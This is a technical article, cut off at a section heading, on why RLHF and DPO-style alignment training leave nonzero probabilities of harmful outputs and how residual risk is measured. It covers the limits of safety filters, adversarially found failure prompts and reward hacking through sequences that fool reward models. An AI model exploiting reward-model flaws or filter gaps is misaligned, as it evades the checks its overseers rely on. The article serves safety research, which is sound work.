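# Nonzero failure probabilities after alignment training: the formal arguments and what they imply for measuring residual risk

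## Preference training and the meaning of a failure probability

In preference training, developers collect judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better, then adjust a language model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This made chatbots polite and useful, and also safer. A model trained this way refuses most requests for instructions for making a poison gas, for example, but not all of them. According to several formal arguments, preference training makes bad behaviour rarer but cannot make it impossible, even if current practice improves. If so, every released model carries some residual risk, the risk that remains after developers have applied all their safety measures, and the practical problem is to measure it.

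Both the formal arguments and the measurements concern failure probabilities. A failure probability is the chance that a model produces an output, or takes a course of action, that is undesirable under a stated definition. This probability is ambiguous unless one specifies whether the model's output, the prompt, or both are random. Different choices can give probabilities that differ by a factor of a million for the same model.

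### From next-token probabilities to an answer

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens and treats the whole model as a probability distribution over texts. The probability of a complete answer y to a prompt x is then a product with one factor per token:

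P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. An ordinary 200-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰ if each token has probability one half. The probability of a single text is therefore a poor guide to failure. A failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that count as failures, and there can be an enormous number of them.

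The per-token probabilities start out as raw scores, or logits, one score z for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives it in the form that includes a temperature, here T:

P(token v) = exp(zᵥ / T) ÷ Σᵤ exp(zᵤ / T)

The lower the temperature T, the more the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring token. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 5 and 0. The weaker token has a probability of about 0.7% at T = 1, 0.0045% at T = 0.5, and 7.6% at T = 2. An ordinary-looking change in temperature, from 0.5 to 2, therefore makes the weaker token more than 1,600 times as likely. Its probability never reaches zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive.

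A program writes an answer by drawing one token at random from the distribution, appending it to the text, and repeating. Deployed models generate text this way by default, according to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026). The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one attempt and a full reply on the next. Some systems also use truncation sampling, which picks a subset of the vocabulary and sets the probability of every other token to zero before the draw (*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, 2023).

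A failure probability therefore applies to a model at particular sampling settings, and the effect of those settings is hard to predict. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports failure rates for four models across a range of temperatures. The rates for GPT-4o, Gemma 3N E4B and Qwen 2.5 7B stayed broadly stable. GPT-OSS 20B failed noticeably less often as the temperature rose, although one might expect added randomness to cause more failures.

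### How preference training changes the distribution

Before preference training, developers pretrain the model by adjusting its parameters to make the tokens in a very large body of text as probable as possible. The result is a model of typical text. Aboulalaâ stresses that a high probability means that text is typical, not that it is correct, and that an ungrammatical sentence has a small but nonzero probability under the true probability distribution of the language. Similarly, people have written insults, bad medical advice and instructions for weapons, so a good model of what people write gives such text some probability.

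A pretrained model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

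Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the first widely used route from one kind of model to the other. In the version that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, it has three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on about 10,000 examples of questions with good answers, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Next they train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r(x, y). Its training data are pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, and the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties those marks to the scores:

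P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two answers have equal scores, the person is equally likely to prefer either one, and if one scores 2 points higher, the person prefers it about 88% of the time. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts. In the last step, the language model generates answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

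Left to itself, that last step goes wrong. The reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model under enough pressure to score well drifts into text that scores highly and reads as nonsense, with repeated phrases or sudden changes of language. The standard remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, the reference model, and to charge the new model for moving away from it. With π for the model in training and ρ for the reference model, training seeks to maximise

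E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ ρ), where KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)), summed over all answers y

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (Lambert writes it as β, which has a different meaning in the theorems about prompting). In the direction used here, the penalty is largest when the model assigns high probability to outputs that the reference model considered very unlikely. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use this penalty. The objective has an exact solution, which is the starting point for the first formal argument.

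Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning algorithm. It works directly on the pairs. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

−log σ( λ log[π(y⁺ | x) / ρ(y⁺ | x)] − λ log[π(y⁻ | x) / ρ(y⁻ | x)] )

At the start π and ρ are the same model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with λ = 0.1 the loss drops to about 0.626. Because the formula uses only ratios, cutting a rejected answer's probability from one half to one quarter lowers the loss exactly as much as cutting it from two in a million to one in a million, even though the first change greatly alters what users see and hardly anyone would notice the second.

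DPO also doesn't determine where the probability goes. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers often fall, with the rejected one falling further, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability moves to behaviours the training data never covered. Nobody knows how much harm this does. The possibility is still worrying for anyone interested in rare failures, because the loss doesn't act directly on failures that nobody thought to write a preference pair for.

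Preference training is now one of many stages. Current recipes also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and some train several specialist models and distil them into one. Applying a theorem about the KL-penalised objective to the final model therefore requires a separate argument.

### Four quantities under one name

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives most of the definitions needed to distinguish failure probabilities from one another. It begins with a test B that returns 1 if an output o shows the unwanted behaviour and 0 otherwise.

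Fix one prompt x and let only the model's answer vary. The chance of a failure is then the prompt's elicitation probability:

p(x) = Pr(B(o) = 1), with o drawn from the model's answers to x

One can estimate a prompt's failure probability by sampling many answers to it and counting the failures. Jones and colleagues did this and found many prompts with nonzero probabilities below 1%, including attempts at misuse that the model refused in nearly every sample.

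Now let the prompt vary too, drawing it from some distribution D. The average failure probability is

p̄ = E[p(x)], with x drawn from D

This is what people usually mean by a failure rate, and what it measures depends on D. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), D is real use. The method takes the opening turns of recent production conversations, has an unreleased model write the next reply, and estimates how often it misbehaves. This estimates prevalence, the share of real or realistic interactions in which a failure occurs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* uses the same formula, but its D is a set of 90 equally weighted test prompts, with 9,000 generations per model. The resulting rate therefore doesn't estimate how often failures occur in ordinary traffic.

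The third quantity drops the averaging and looks for the most dangerous prompt. Jones and colleagues define the worst-query risk as the largest elicitation probability among n sampled prompts:

max( p(x₁), p(x₂), …, p(xₙ) )

This is a maximum over a sample, so it can only stay level or grow as the sample gets bigger, and they use its growth to forecast risks at scales beyond their tests. Theorems about adversarial prompts concern a different and larger quantity, the maximum over every possible prompt, which can't be determined from any finite sample.

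Last comes the deployment as a whole. Users send n prompts, the model answers each once, and the question is whether at least one answer is a failure. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk:

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ))

Each bracketed term is the probability that one prompt does not elicit a failure, so the product is the probability that none of them do. In the experiments, the probability that at least one prompt elicits a failure could be high even when no single prompt had a high elicitation probability.

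Any arbitrary choice in defining B affects all four. To measure whether a model gives away instructions for a dangerous chemical, Jones and colleagues used several proxies. The one that takes the least computation is the probability of one exact sentence. It excludes replies that list the same ingredients in a different order, which would be just as useful to a malicious reader. Counting every sampled answer that contains a telltale keyword comes closer to measuring the real concern, but takes far more computation. A model could have a reported failure probability of 10⁻⁶ for one exact sentence and still have a much larger probability of giving useful instructions.

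### One in a million, a million times

Suppose every query to a model has a failure probability of p = 10⁻⁶ and users send n = 1,000,000 queries. The expected number of failures is n × p = 1. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

When one failure is expected, the chance is about 37% for no failures, 37% for exactly one and 26% for two or more. Large services handle far more queries than this example assumes, with Jones and colleagues describing billions per day. At one billion queries, the same p gives a thousand expected failures, and a day without any is virtually impossible. To bring the daily chance of at least one failure back down to 63%, p would have to be 10⁻⁹.

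The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not change the chance of another. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* also makes this assumption for the expected number of failures, and presents its formula only as a first-order approximation that leaves out correlated, adaptive and adversarial behaviour. The expected number does not need independence, because expectations add up whether or not the events are linked, but the chance of at least one failure does. Suppose a faulty configuration gets into one deployment in a hundred and causes a hundred failures there, while the other ninety-nine have none. The average is still one failure per deployment, but the chance that a deployment has any failures falls from 63% to 1%.

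### Two models with the same average

Two models can have the same average failure probability but fail in very different ways. Suppose both average 10⁻⁶ on the same distribution of prompts. Model A has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a bad answer to any prompt. Model B always fails on one narrow class of prompts, which makes up a millionth of the traffic, and never fails on the rest.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
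|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 10⁻⁶, for every prompt | 1 inside the class, 0 outside it |
| Average over prompts | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Worst of all possible prompts | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Worst of a million sampled prompts | 10⁻⁶ | 1 with a chance of 63%, otherwise 0 |
| Million-query deployment, prompts not yet known | 63% | 63% |
| Million-query deployment, prompts known | 63% | 100% or 0 |

The two models have the same average failure probability by construction. They also have the same deployment risk, as long as the prompts are independent draws that nobody has seen yet. This holds for any pair of models with equal averages, because averaging the aggregate-risk formula over independent prompts gives 1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ, which depends only on p̄. Once the prompts are known, the models' risks differ, because the prompts fully determine whether model B fails, while model A's outcome on each of the million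 prompts is still random.

The elicitation probability and the worst prompt distinguish the two models, provided that evaluators test the right prompts. If they sample an ordinary prompt ten thousand times, they will almost certainly see no failures from either model.

The difference between the models matters once users' prompts are no longer independent draws. A user who sends model A the same bad request a thousand times has a 0.1% chance of getting a failure. A user who finds the class of prompts on which model B fails gets one on the first attempt, as does anyone who reads about the class and tries it. If a thousand people do so, model B fails a thousand times, while the expected number of failures from model A on the same prompts is 0.001. However, model B is far easier to repair, because a filter that recognises the class removes every failure. A prompt filter cannot do this for model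 A, because its failures are not confined to a recognisable class of prompts.

Real models have some of both. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports clustered failures, as in model B. Each of the 15 worst medical questions in its test set drew a high-risk error from between 52.9% and 97.1% of the 34 models tested. These percentages are shares of models, not of repeated answers from one model, so they are not elicitation probabilities, but they do show that the risk is concentrated in particular questions. Jones and colleagues found that many individually unlikely failures can add up to a high aggregate risk, which points towards model A.

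A dangerous class of prompts can also have an irregular boundary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 25 rewrites of a harmful query with the same meaning could have quite different probabilities of a harmful answer. An estimate from a single prompt is not indicative of how the model behaves, but estimates from several prompts gave a good approximation of the risk on new ones. A filter built around the wording of one known bad prompt may therefore miss similar prompts that are also dangerous.

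### Above zero, above a number, and large enough to matter

Someone who says that a model's failures are inevitable may mean that the probability of failure is above zero, that it exceeds a stated number such as 10⁻⁶, or that it is large enough to matter in practice. A proof establishes the second claim only if it gives a numerical lower bound.

The first claim can be true but nearly uninformative. Both 10⁻³ and 10⁻³⁰⁰ are above zero, but at a billion queries a day, a failure with the smaller probability would not be expected within the lifetime of the universe. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) study a related case in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Earlier theorems had established that every language model must give false answers on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki and colleagues accept this, but prove that the probability of meeting such an input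 can be made arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good training data and some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be.

The two results are compatible because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. If the chance that a prompt is longer than k characters halves each time k increases by one, then the prompts longer than 20 characters form an infinite set with a total probability of less than one in a million. Their models are deterministic, so each prompt's elicitation probability is 0 or 1, as with model B. Only the prompt is random, so an argument about randomly sampled answers needs its own proof.

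Getting from the second claim to the third requires facts that no theorem about training contains: how many queries the model will receive, whether anyone is trying to find its weaknesses, what else could prevent a bad output from causing harm, and how bad the harm would be. Suzuki and colleagues leave practical significance to the field of application, but note that information theorists routinely treat errors of arbitrarily small probability as negligible. That convention suits a garbled message, which the sender can transmit again, but it transfers poorly to the cases that concern Jones and colleagues, where a single failure can be catastrophic. At a billion queries a day, a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ means a thousand failures daily, which is tolerable for clumsy email summaries but not for working instructions for a nerve agent.

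## Why reweighting outputs leaves every output possible

In the exact solution of the KL-penalised RLHF objective, every output keeps some of the probability that the reference model gave it. How much it keeps depends on the spread of the rewards and the strength of the penalty, and ordinary values of these can produce either hundreds of failures a day or none in the lifetime of the universe.

### The optimum, step by step

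Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Training then seeks the π that maximises

Σ π(y) · r(y) − λ · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / ρ(y))

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the standard proof. Divide everything by λ, which doesn't change where the maximum lies, and move the reward inside the logarithm:

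Σ π(y) · log( ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / π(y) )

The numerator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

π\*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

In terms of π\*, the objective divided by λ is log Z − KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the only optimum.

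The trained probability of an answer is its reference probability times exp(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time, refusal has a reward of 1, compliance has a reward of 0, and λ is 0.1. Refusal then has a weight of 0.99 × e¹⁰, or about 21,800, and compliance has a weight of 0.01. After training, the model complies about 5 times in 10 million. No finite reward for compliance, however low, would make this probability zero, because the exponential of a finite number is positive.

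It is tempting to conclude that the KL penalty forbids zeros. It doesn't. Deleting the harmful answer from the reference model altogether gives a KL divergence of −log(0.99), about 0.01, which at λ = 0.1 costs a thousandth of a reward point. The reason that the optimum keeps a trace of the harmful answer is more delicate, and it is visible in the derivation by Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, which uses a Lagrange multiplier. The marginal gain from giving answer y a little more probability is

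r(y) − λ · (log(π(y)/ρ(y)) + 1)

and this grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero. However bad the answer, the first sliver of probability pays for itself. But the sliver is worth very little in total. If the failure probability at the optimum is q, removing it entirely lowers the objective by −λ · log(1 − q), or roughly λq. In the example that is about 0.00000005 of a reward point, far too little for any practical training run to notice.

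*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that with no penalty (λ = 0), the optimum puts probability 1 on the highest-reward answer and 0 on all the others. Failure is then impossible unless that answer is itself a failure, in which case failure is certain.

### How much probability survives

The same formula gives a floor with a size. It is easiest to state in odds, the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. Suppose that all the rewards for a prompt lie between m and m + D. Training multiplies the reference probability of each failure by at least exp(m/λ)/Z, and that of each acceptable answer by at most exp((m + D)/λ)/Z. Divide the first by the second, and both m and Z cancel:

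odds of failure after training ≥ odds of failure before training × exp(−D/λ)

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives the corresponding bound for single outputs, under which training cannot multiply or divide the probability of any output by more than exp(D/λ).

The odds bound can't be improved without knowing more about the rewards, because some cases meet it exactly. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a toy model with one good output and many bad ones, where the true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for every bad one. In this model, the failure probability after training equals the bound. If a reward model separates good outputs from bad ones less cleanly, the failure probability after training is higher.

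For a prompt on which the reference model fails 1% of the time, the bound gives the following:

| D/λ | Smallest possible failure probability | With a billion such prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | about 460 failures a day |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | one failure every 48 days |
| 30 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | one failure every 2,900 years |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | one failure every 1.4 trillion years |

The same theorem covers all four rows, and the rows are not far apart in practice. At λ = 0.1, the first row corresponds to a reward gap of 1 and the last to a gap of 5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters prefer the better answer 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 99.3% of the time at a gap of 5. Somewhere between those two levels of agreement, the guaranteed floor becomes too low to matter.

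The bound also applies to traffic as a whole. Each prompt's failure probability after training is at least exp(−D/λ) times what it was before, so the same holds for the average over any distribution of prompts, as long as D is large enough to cover every prompt. The average can hide large differences between prompts. If the reference model fails on a prompt 99% of the time, then at D/λ = 10 the floor is 0.45%, nearly ten thousand times the floor for a prompt that starts at 1%. If the reference model always fails on a prompt, reweighting cannot lower that probability, because there is no acceptable answer to move probability to.

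All this assumes that failures get low rewards. If they get high rewards, the same exponential makes them more likely. In a second version of the toy model, Dandapanthula and colleagues use an automated judge that mistakenly prefers the bad outputs by a margin γ, so training multiplies the odds of failure by exp(γ/λ). With γ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the probability of failure rises from one in a million to about 2%. A developer who checked the judge against typical outputs before training would have found it nearly perfect, because it is wrong only about outputs that almost never come up at that stage. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, Dandapanthula and colleagues found that correcting the judge with ordinary samples didn't fix the problem, but correcting it with samples weighted towards outputs that training might make more common reduced it.

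### The argument without a formula

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, make a more general argument that doesn't depend on any particular objective. They call a training method support-preserving if every output with a positive probability before training still has one afterwards:

P_before(y | x) > 0 implies P_after(y | x) > 0

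The paper counts RLHF, DPO-like methods and exponential reweighting as support-preserving, provided that nothing sets a probability to exactly zero. It contrasts them with an "ideal eliminator", which removes every harmful output from the original model's distribution and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

The first theorem is that if harmful outputs had positive total probability before training, they still have it afterwards. The harmful probability after training is the sum, over harmful outputs, of the old probability times the ratio of new to old, and a sum of positive terms is positive. The theorem assumes that the ratio is positive on essentially all harmful outputs, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. This assumption is justified for KL-penalised training, because the ratio is exp(r(y)/λ)/Z, which is positive. For any other method, someone has to prove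 that the ratio is positive, which is harder than proving the theorem itself.

The main result is a "residual-harm" proposition about a trained model with a safety filter around it. It assumes that training was support-preserving, that a randomly drawn prompt has some chance of still allowing a harmful answer, and that the filter may query the model at most q times per prompt before it selects an output. Dutt and colleagues assert that there is a constant c_q > 0 such that no such filter can bring the rate of harmful outputs below c_q. They argue from the first theorem that harmful outputs survive training, and from two further theorems about the difficulty of filtering that a filter with limited queries cannot reliably exclude all of them.

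As worded, the proposition is too strong, because a filter that ignores the model and always returns "I can't help with that" makes no queries and never produces a harmful output. The proposition needs a further condition, such as requiring the filter to return one of the answers it has sampled. With that condition, the proof is easy. If a prompt's elicitation probability is p, all q independent samples are harmful with probability p^q, and the filter must then return a harmful answer. Averaging over prompts gives a positive floor, but it can be very small. For a prompt with p = 1%, the floor is 10⁻⁸ at q = 4 and 10⁻¹²⁸ at q = 64. Dutt and colleagues give no value for c_q.

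They also ran experiments on indirectly worded cybersecurity requests and on prompts from the unsafe part of the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. In the simplest design, a filter sampled up to 64 answers per prompt and returned the one with the lowest risk score. As the number of sampled answers rose from 1 to 16 to 64, the share of harmful outputs fell from 42% to 28% to 26% for LLaMA-3.2 (3B), from 31% to 18% to 15% for Nemotron-Super (70B), and from 24% to 12% to 9% for Nemotron-3-Super (120B). Two other filter designs did slightly worse, and no combination of model and filter reduced the share to zero. In a separate small test of five better-known models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each produced harmful output under at least one set of defences.

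Dutt and colleagues interpret the flattening as a harm floor that fits their theory, but it is weak evidence for one. The largest model's rate was still falling by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries, so the curve may not have levelled off. The experiments also did not compare any model before and after preference training, which a test of support preservation would need. A 9% rate is also too high to look like what remains of a very small probability. One would expect a plateau that high if the model gave a harmful answer to some prompts nearly every time, or if the filter's risk score and the definition of harm disagreed about certain answers. The paper supports the second explanation. Keyword rules determined both the risk scores and the harm labels, and the harmful answers that got through typically had an educational framing or combined usable instructions with a disclaimer.

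They present the measured floors as evidence about the settings they tested, not as lower bounds for every system, and they do not claim that alignment is impossible or that existing systems are bound to be unsafe. They suggest changing what a model can represent or how it reasons, or giving safety components more direct access to the properties that make an output harmful. *The Off-Support Barrier* (2026) instead proposes using training to make bad courses of action less likely and the software around the model to make the worst ones impossible.

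### What a positive probability is worth

Every version of the argument requires the reference model to give failures a nonzero probability. Language models almost always meet this condition. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that the softmax never gives a token zero probability, so every finite text that the generation rules permit is possible. Truncated decoding is an exception because it sets the probability of some tokens to zero.

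The trained model ends in a softmax, so all its outputs have positive probability whatever the training method was, with or without a KL penalty. The same holds for an untrained network with random parameters. If that network spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, any given 200-token text, including a correct recipe for a nerve agent, has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴⁰. The claim that failures remain possible therefore follows from the output layer alone. The reweighting formula adds the ratio between an output's probabilities before and after training, which is informative only if the reference probability was appreciable.

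So it matters where the reference probability came from. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) explains why pretraining leaves some probability everywhere. The loss on each observed word is −log P(word), which goes to infinity as the probability goes to zero. There is no way to tell in advance which words will never appear in a given context, so a model does best by giving every word some probability. The paper treats a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of the language and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution. If smoothing makes up at most 20% of the mixture and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, a word that never follows in real text gets a probability of at most about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

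This is an idealisation, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, but it separates two kinds of failure that are both within the model's support. A failure that requires twenty such words in a row, each with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶, has a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰⁸ before any preference training, and can be ignored. Instructions that people have written, and that the model has learned to continue, may have a reference probability of 1% on the wrong prompt. Between these are failures in which one improbable word is enough to start a continuation that the model has learned well. At a billion queries a day, a word with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per query would occur about four thousand times a day.

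Wu and colleagues propose replacing exact support with a threshold, so that an outcome counts as accessible if its probability is above some ε or, in practice, if it appears in a fixed number of samples. They applied this to correct solutions rather than failures, comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For one model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, they allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each of 3,404 questions. Both versions solved 2,388 of these at least once, the original alone solved another 175, and the trained version alone solved another 48. Training left the exact support unchanged, but it made some solutions too rare to appear in the samples and a smaller number common enough to appear, a difference that a user might notice. Mathematically, the same can happen to failures.

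ProRL's recipe also weakens the odds bound, because it periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. Each replacement restarts the bound from a lower level, so the exponents add up. Five rounds at D/λ = 10 give the same bound as one round at D/λ = 50. A developer could therefore move from the first row of the table to the last without changing the rewards or the penalty.

### When the rewards have no bound

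The odds bound also needs D to be finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that it always is, strictly speaking, because a reward model that reads texts of limited length can produce only finitely many scores. But a finite D can still be too large to give a useful floor. The paper reports a search for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, would score highly. The search found one that scored 2.24, while ordinary chatbot text averaged 0.33, so D, the range of scores, is at least 1.9. With λ = 0.1, a range of 1.9 puts the guaranteed floor for a 1% failure below one in ten billion. Including the model's lowest scores would widen the range and lower the floor further.

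Kwa and colleagues focused mainly on very high rewards. If rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference model shrinks towards zero, by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous score. With such heavy-tailed rewards, the sum Z is infinite and the reweighting formula has no solution. The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text, so this case seems to limit the theorem's scope rather than describe current practice.

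A more ordinary problem arises at the bottom of the range when every rater prefers answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry model must then give this preference a probability of 1, but σ(z) reaches 1 only when z is infinite. The reward gap is therefore infinite, exp(−D/λ) is zero, and the optimum gives answer B zero probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues stress that this holds for every value of λ. Strengthening the penalty doesn't help, because an infinite gap divided by any finite λ is still infinite.

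Small datasets often show unanimous preferences even though people rarely all agree. If 80% of people prefer A, three independent comparisons will all favour A about half the time, and a single comparison is always unanimous. In a small experiment with three possible answers and one comparison for each pair, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that DPO converged on always giving the top-ranked answer, however strong the penalty. They expect RLHF to be less vulnerable because its separate reward model tends to underfit, which keeps the rewards finite and helps keep the trained model close to the reference.

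Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose an alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), whose reward is the probability that an answer beats a randomly drawn competitor. This lies between 0 and 1, so D is at most 1. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and raters unanimously prefer the first. Under IPO the second keeps a probability of 38% at λ = 1 and 0.7% at λ = 0.1, while under DPO it goes to zero in both cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider keeping the second answer possible an advantage, since a handful of labels shouldn't be able to erase an answer. It is a drawback when the answer is a failure that everyone agrees is unacceptable. At λ = 0.1, a failure that starts at 1% keeps a probability of at least 5 in 10 million at IPO's optimum, however strongly the raters reject it.

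Even under DPO, an output's probability reaches zero only in the limit, because a softmax needs infinitely large score differences to produce a zero and training stops after finitely many steps. When people unanimously reject an output, its probability therefore stays positive, but λ no longer gives a lower bound on it. This loss is most complete for the failures on which people agree most.

### Models that are not at the optimum

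All the quantitative results describe the optimum, which real training only approximates. Zhao calls the formula an idealised calculation because no one can enumerate every possible answer. Training algorithms instead sample some answers, score them and adjust the model in limited steps.

The gap between the optimum and real models appears to be large. Suppose that raters prefer an acceptable answer to a harmful one only 80% of the time, that the rewards reflect this accurately, and that λ is 0.1. If the reference model fails on a prompt half the time, the optimal model would fail on it about once in a million samples. Yet Dutt and colleagues recorded harmful outputs from 24% or more of their test prompts, with a single sample per prompt. Their prompts were adversarial, their labels were crude, and the penalties used in training those models are unknown, but a discrepancy of five orders of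 magnitude is hard to explain that way. Either the rewards did not mark those answers as bad or training stopped well short of the optimum, so failures at such rates are not the unavoidable ones described by the theorem.

Stopping short of the optimum lowers the objective very little. In the example with the 1% failure, a reward gap of 1 and λ = 0.1, a model that fails once in ten thousand times fails over 200 times as often as the optimum, but its score is only about 0.00004 of a reward point lower.

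## Why the training signal fades as a behaviour becomes rare

Real training stops short of the optimum partly because reinforcement learning acts mainly on failures that appear in the model's sampled answers. As a failure becomes rarer, it appears in fewer samples, and each further reduction takes longer. Some failures therefore remain even without a KL penalty, although in this case more training would reduce them.

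### One good output and one bad output

Take a prompt with two possible outputs, a good one with reward D and a bad one with reward 0. The model has a score for each, and p is the softmax probability of the bad output. Policy gradient, the family of methods behind most RLHF, moves each score in the direction that raises the average reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the slope for a softmax choice:

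slope for output a = π(a) · (r(a) − average reward)

The average reward is (1 − p)D, so the slope is −D · p(1 − p) for the bad output and +D · p(1 − p) for the good one. With step size η, each update lowers the bad output's score, relative to the good one's, by 2ηD · p(1 − p). The softmax turns this shift into a change in probability by multiplying it by p(1 − p) again. For small p, this gives

change in p per step ≈ −2ηD · p²

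One factor of p reflects how often the bad output occurs, and the other reflects how little a small probability moves when its score changes. It follows that 1/p grows by about 2ηD at every step:

p after t steps ≈ 1 / (1/p₀ + 2ηD · t)

After enough steps the starting value p₀ no longer matters and p is roughly 1/(2ηD · t), so each tenfold reduction takes ten times as many steps as the last. With D = 1 and η = 0.4, going from 1% to 0.1% takes about 1,100 steps, and going from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 11,000 more. Reaching one in a million takes 1.25 million steps in total, and one in a billion takes 1.25 billion.

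Mei and colleagues prove bounds for any number of outputs that agree with this. The shortfall in average reward, here D · p, is eventually at least D²/(6t) for any step size up to 1. At η = 0.4 it is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best output has during training. For D = 1 and a start at p = 1%, these bounds are 0.17/t and 5.1/t, and the derivation gives 1.25/t. (The main theorem omits the 5, which appears in the lemma behind it. Without the 5, the upper bound would fail in this example after several hundred steps.)

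With three outputs, the 1/t phase can take a long time to begin. Mei and colleagues simulate rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, starting with 94% of the probability on the worst output. If the best output starts at 5% and the middle one at 1%, training gets close to the optimum within 100 steps. If those two values are swapped, the model first drifts towards the middle output and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. A failure that the reward model penalises only slightly could behave like the middle output, in which case training would make it more common before making it rarer.

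### Zero in the limit, or not

Without a penalty, the behaviour's probability p is above zero after any finite number of steps but tends to zero as training continues. With a KL penalty, the limit is above zero, because the optimum only reweights the reference model's outputs and doesn't remove any of them. Mei and colleagues analyse an entropy penalty, which is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model gives every output the same probability. They prove that training with this penalty converges exponentially fast to a distribution in which every output remains possible.

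Exponentially fast convergence can still be slow, because the proven rate is proportional to the smallest probability in the distribution. A failure therefore slows its own removal as it becomes rare. In the two-output example with λ = 0.1, the limit is 4.5 failures in 100,000. Near that limit, halving the remaining distance to it takes about 190,000 steps at the same step size.

A developer who measures a failure rate of one in ten thousand cannot tell from that rate alone whether training is unfinished or the model is already at its optimum. If training is unfinished, ten times as many steps might bring the rate down to one in a hundred thousand. More steps will not help a model that is already at its optimum, so the developer has to weaken the penalty or change the rewards.

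### Batches without failures

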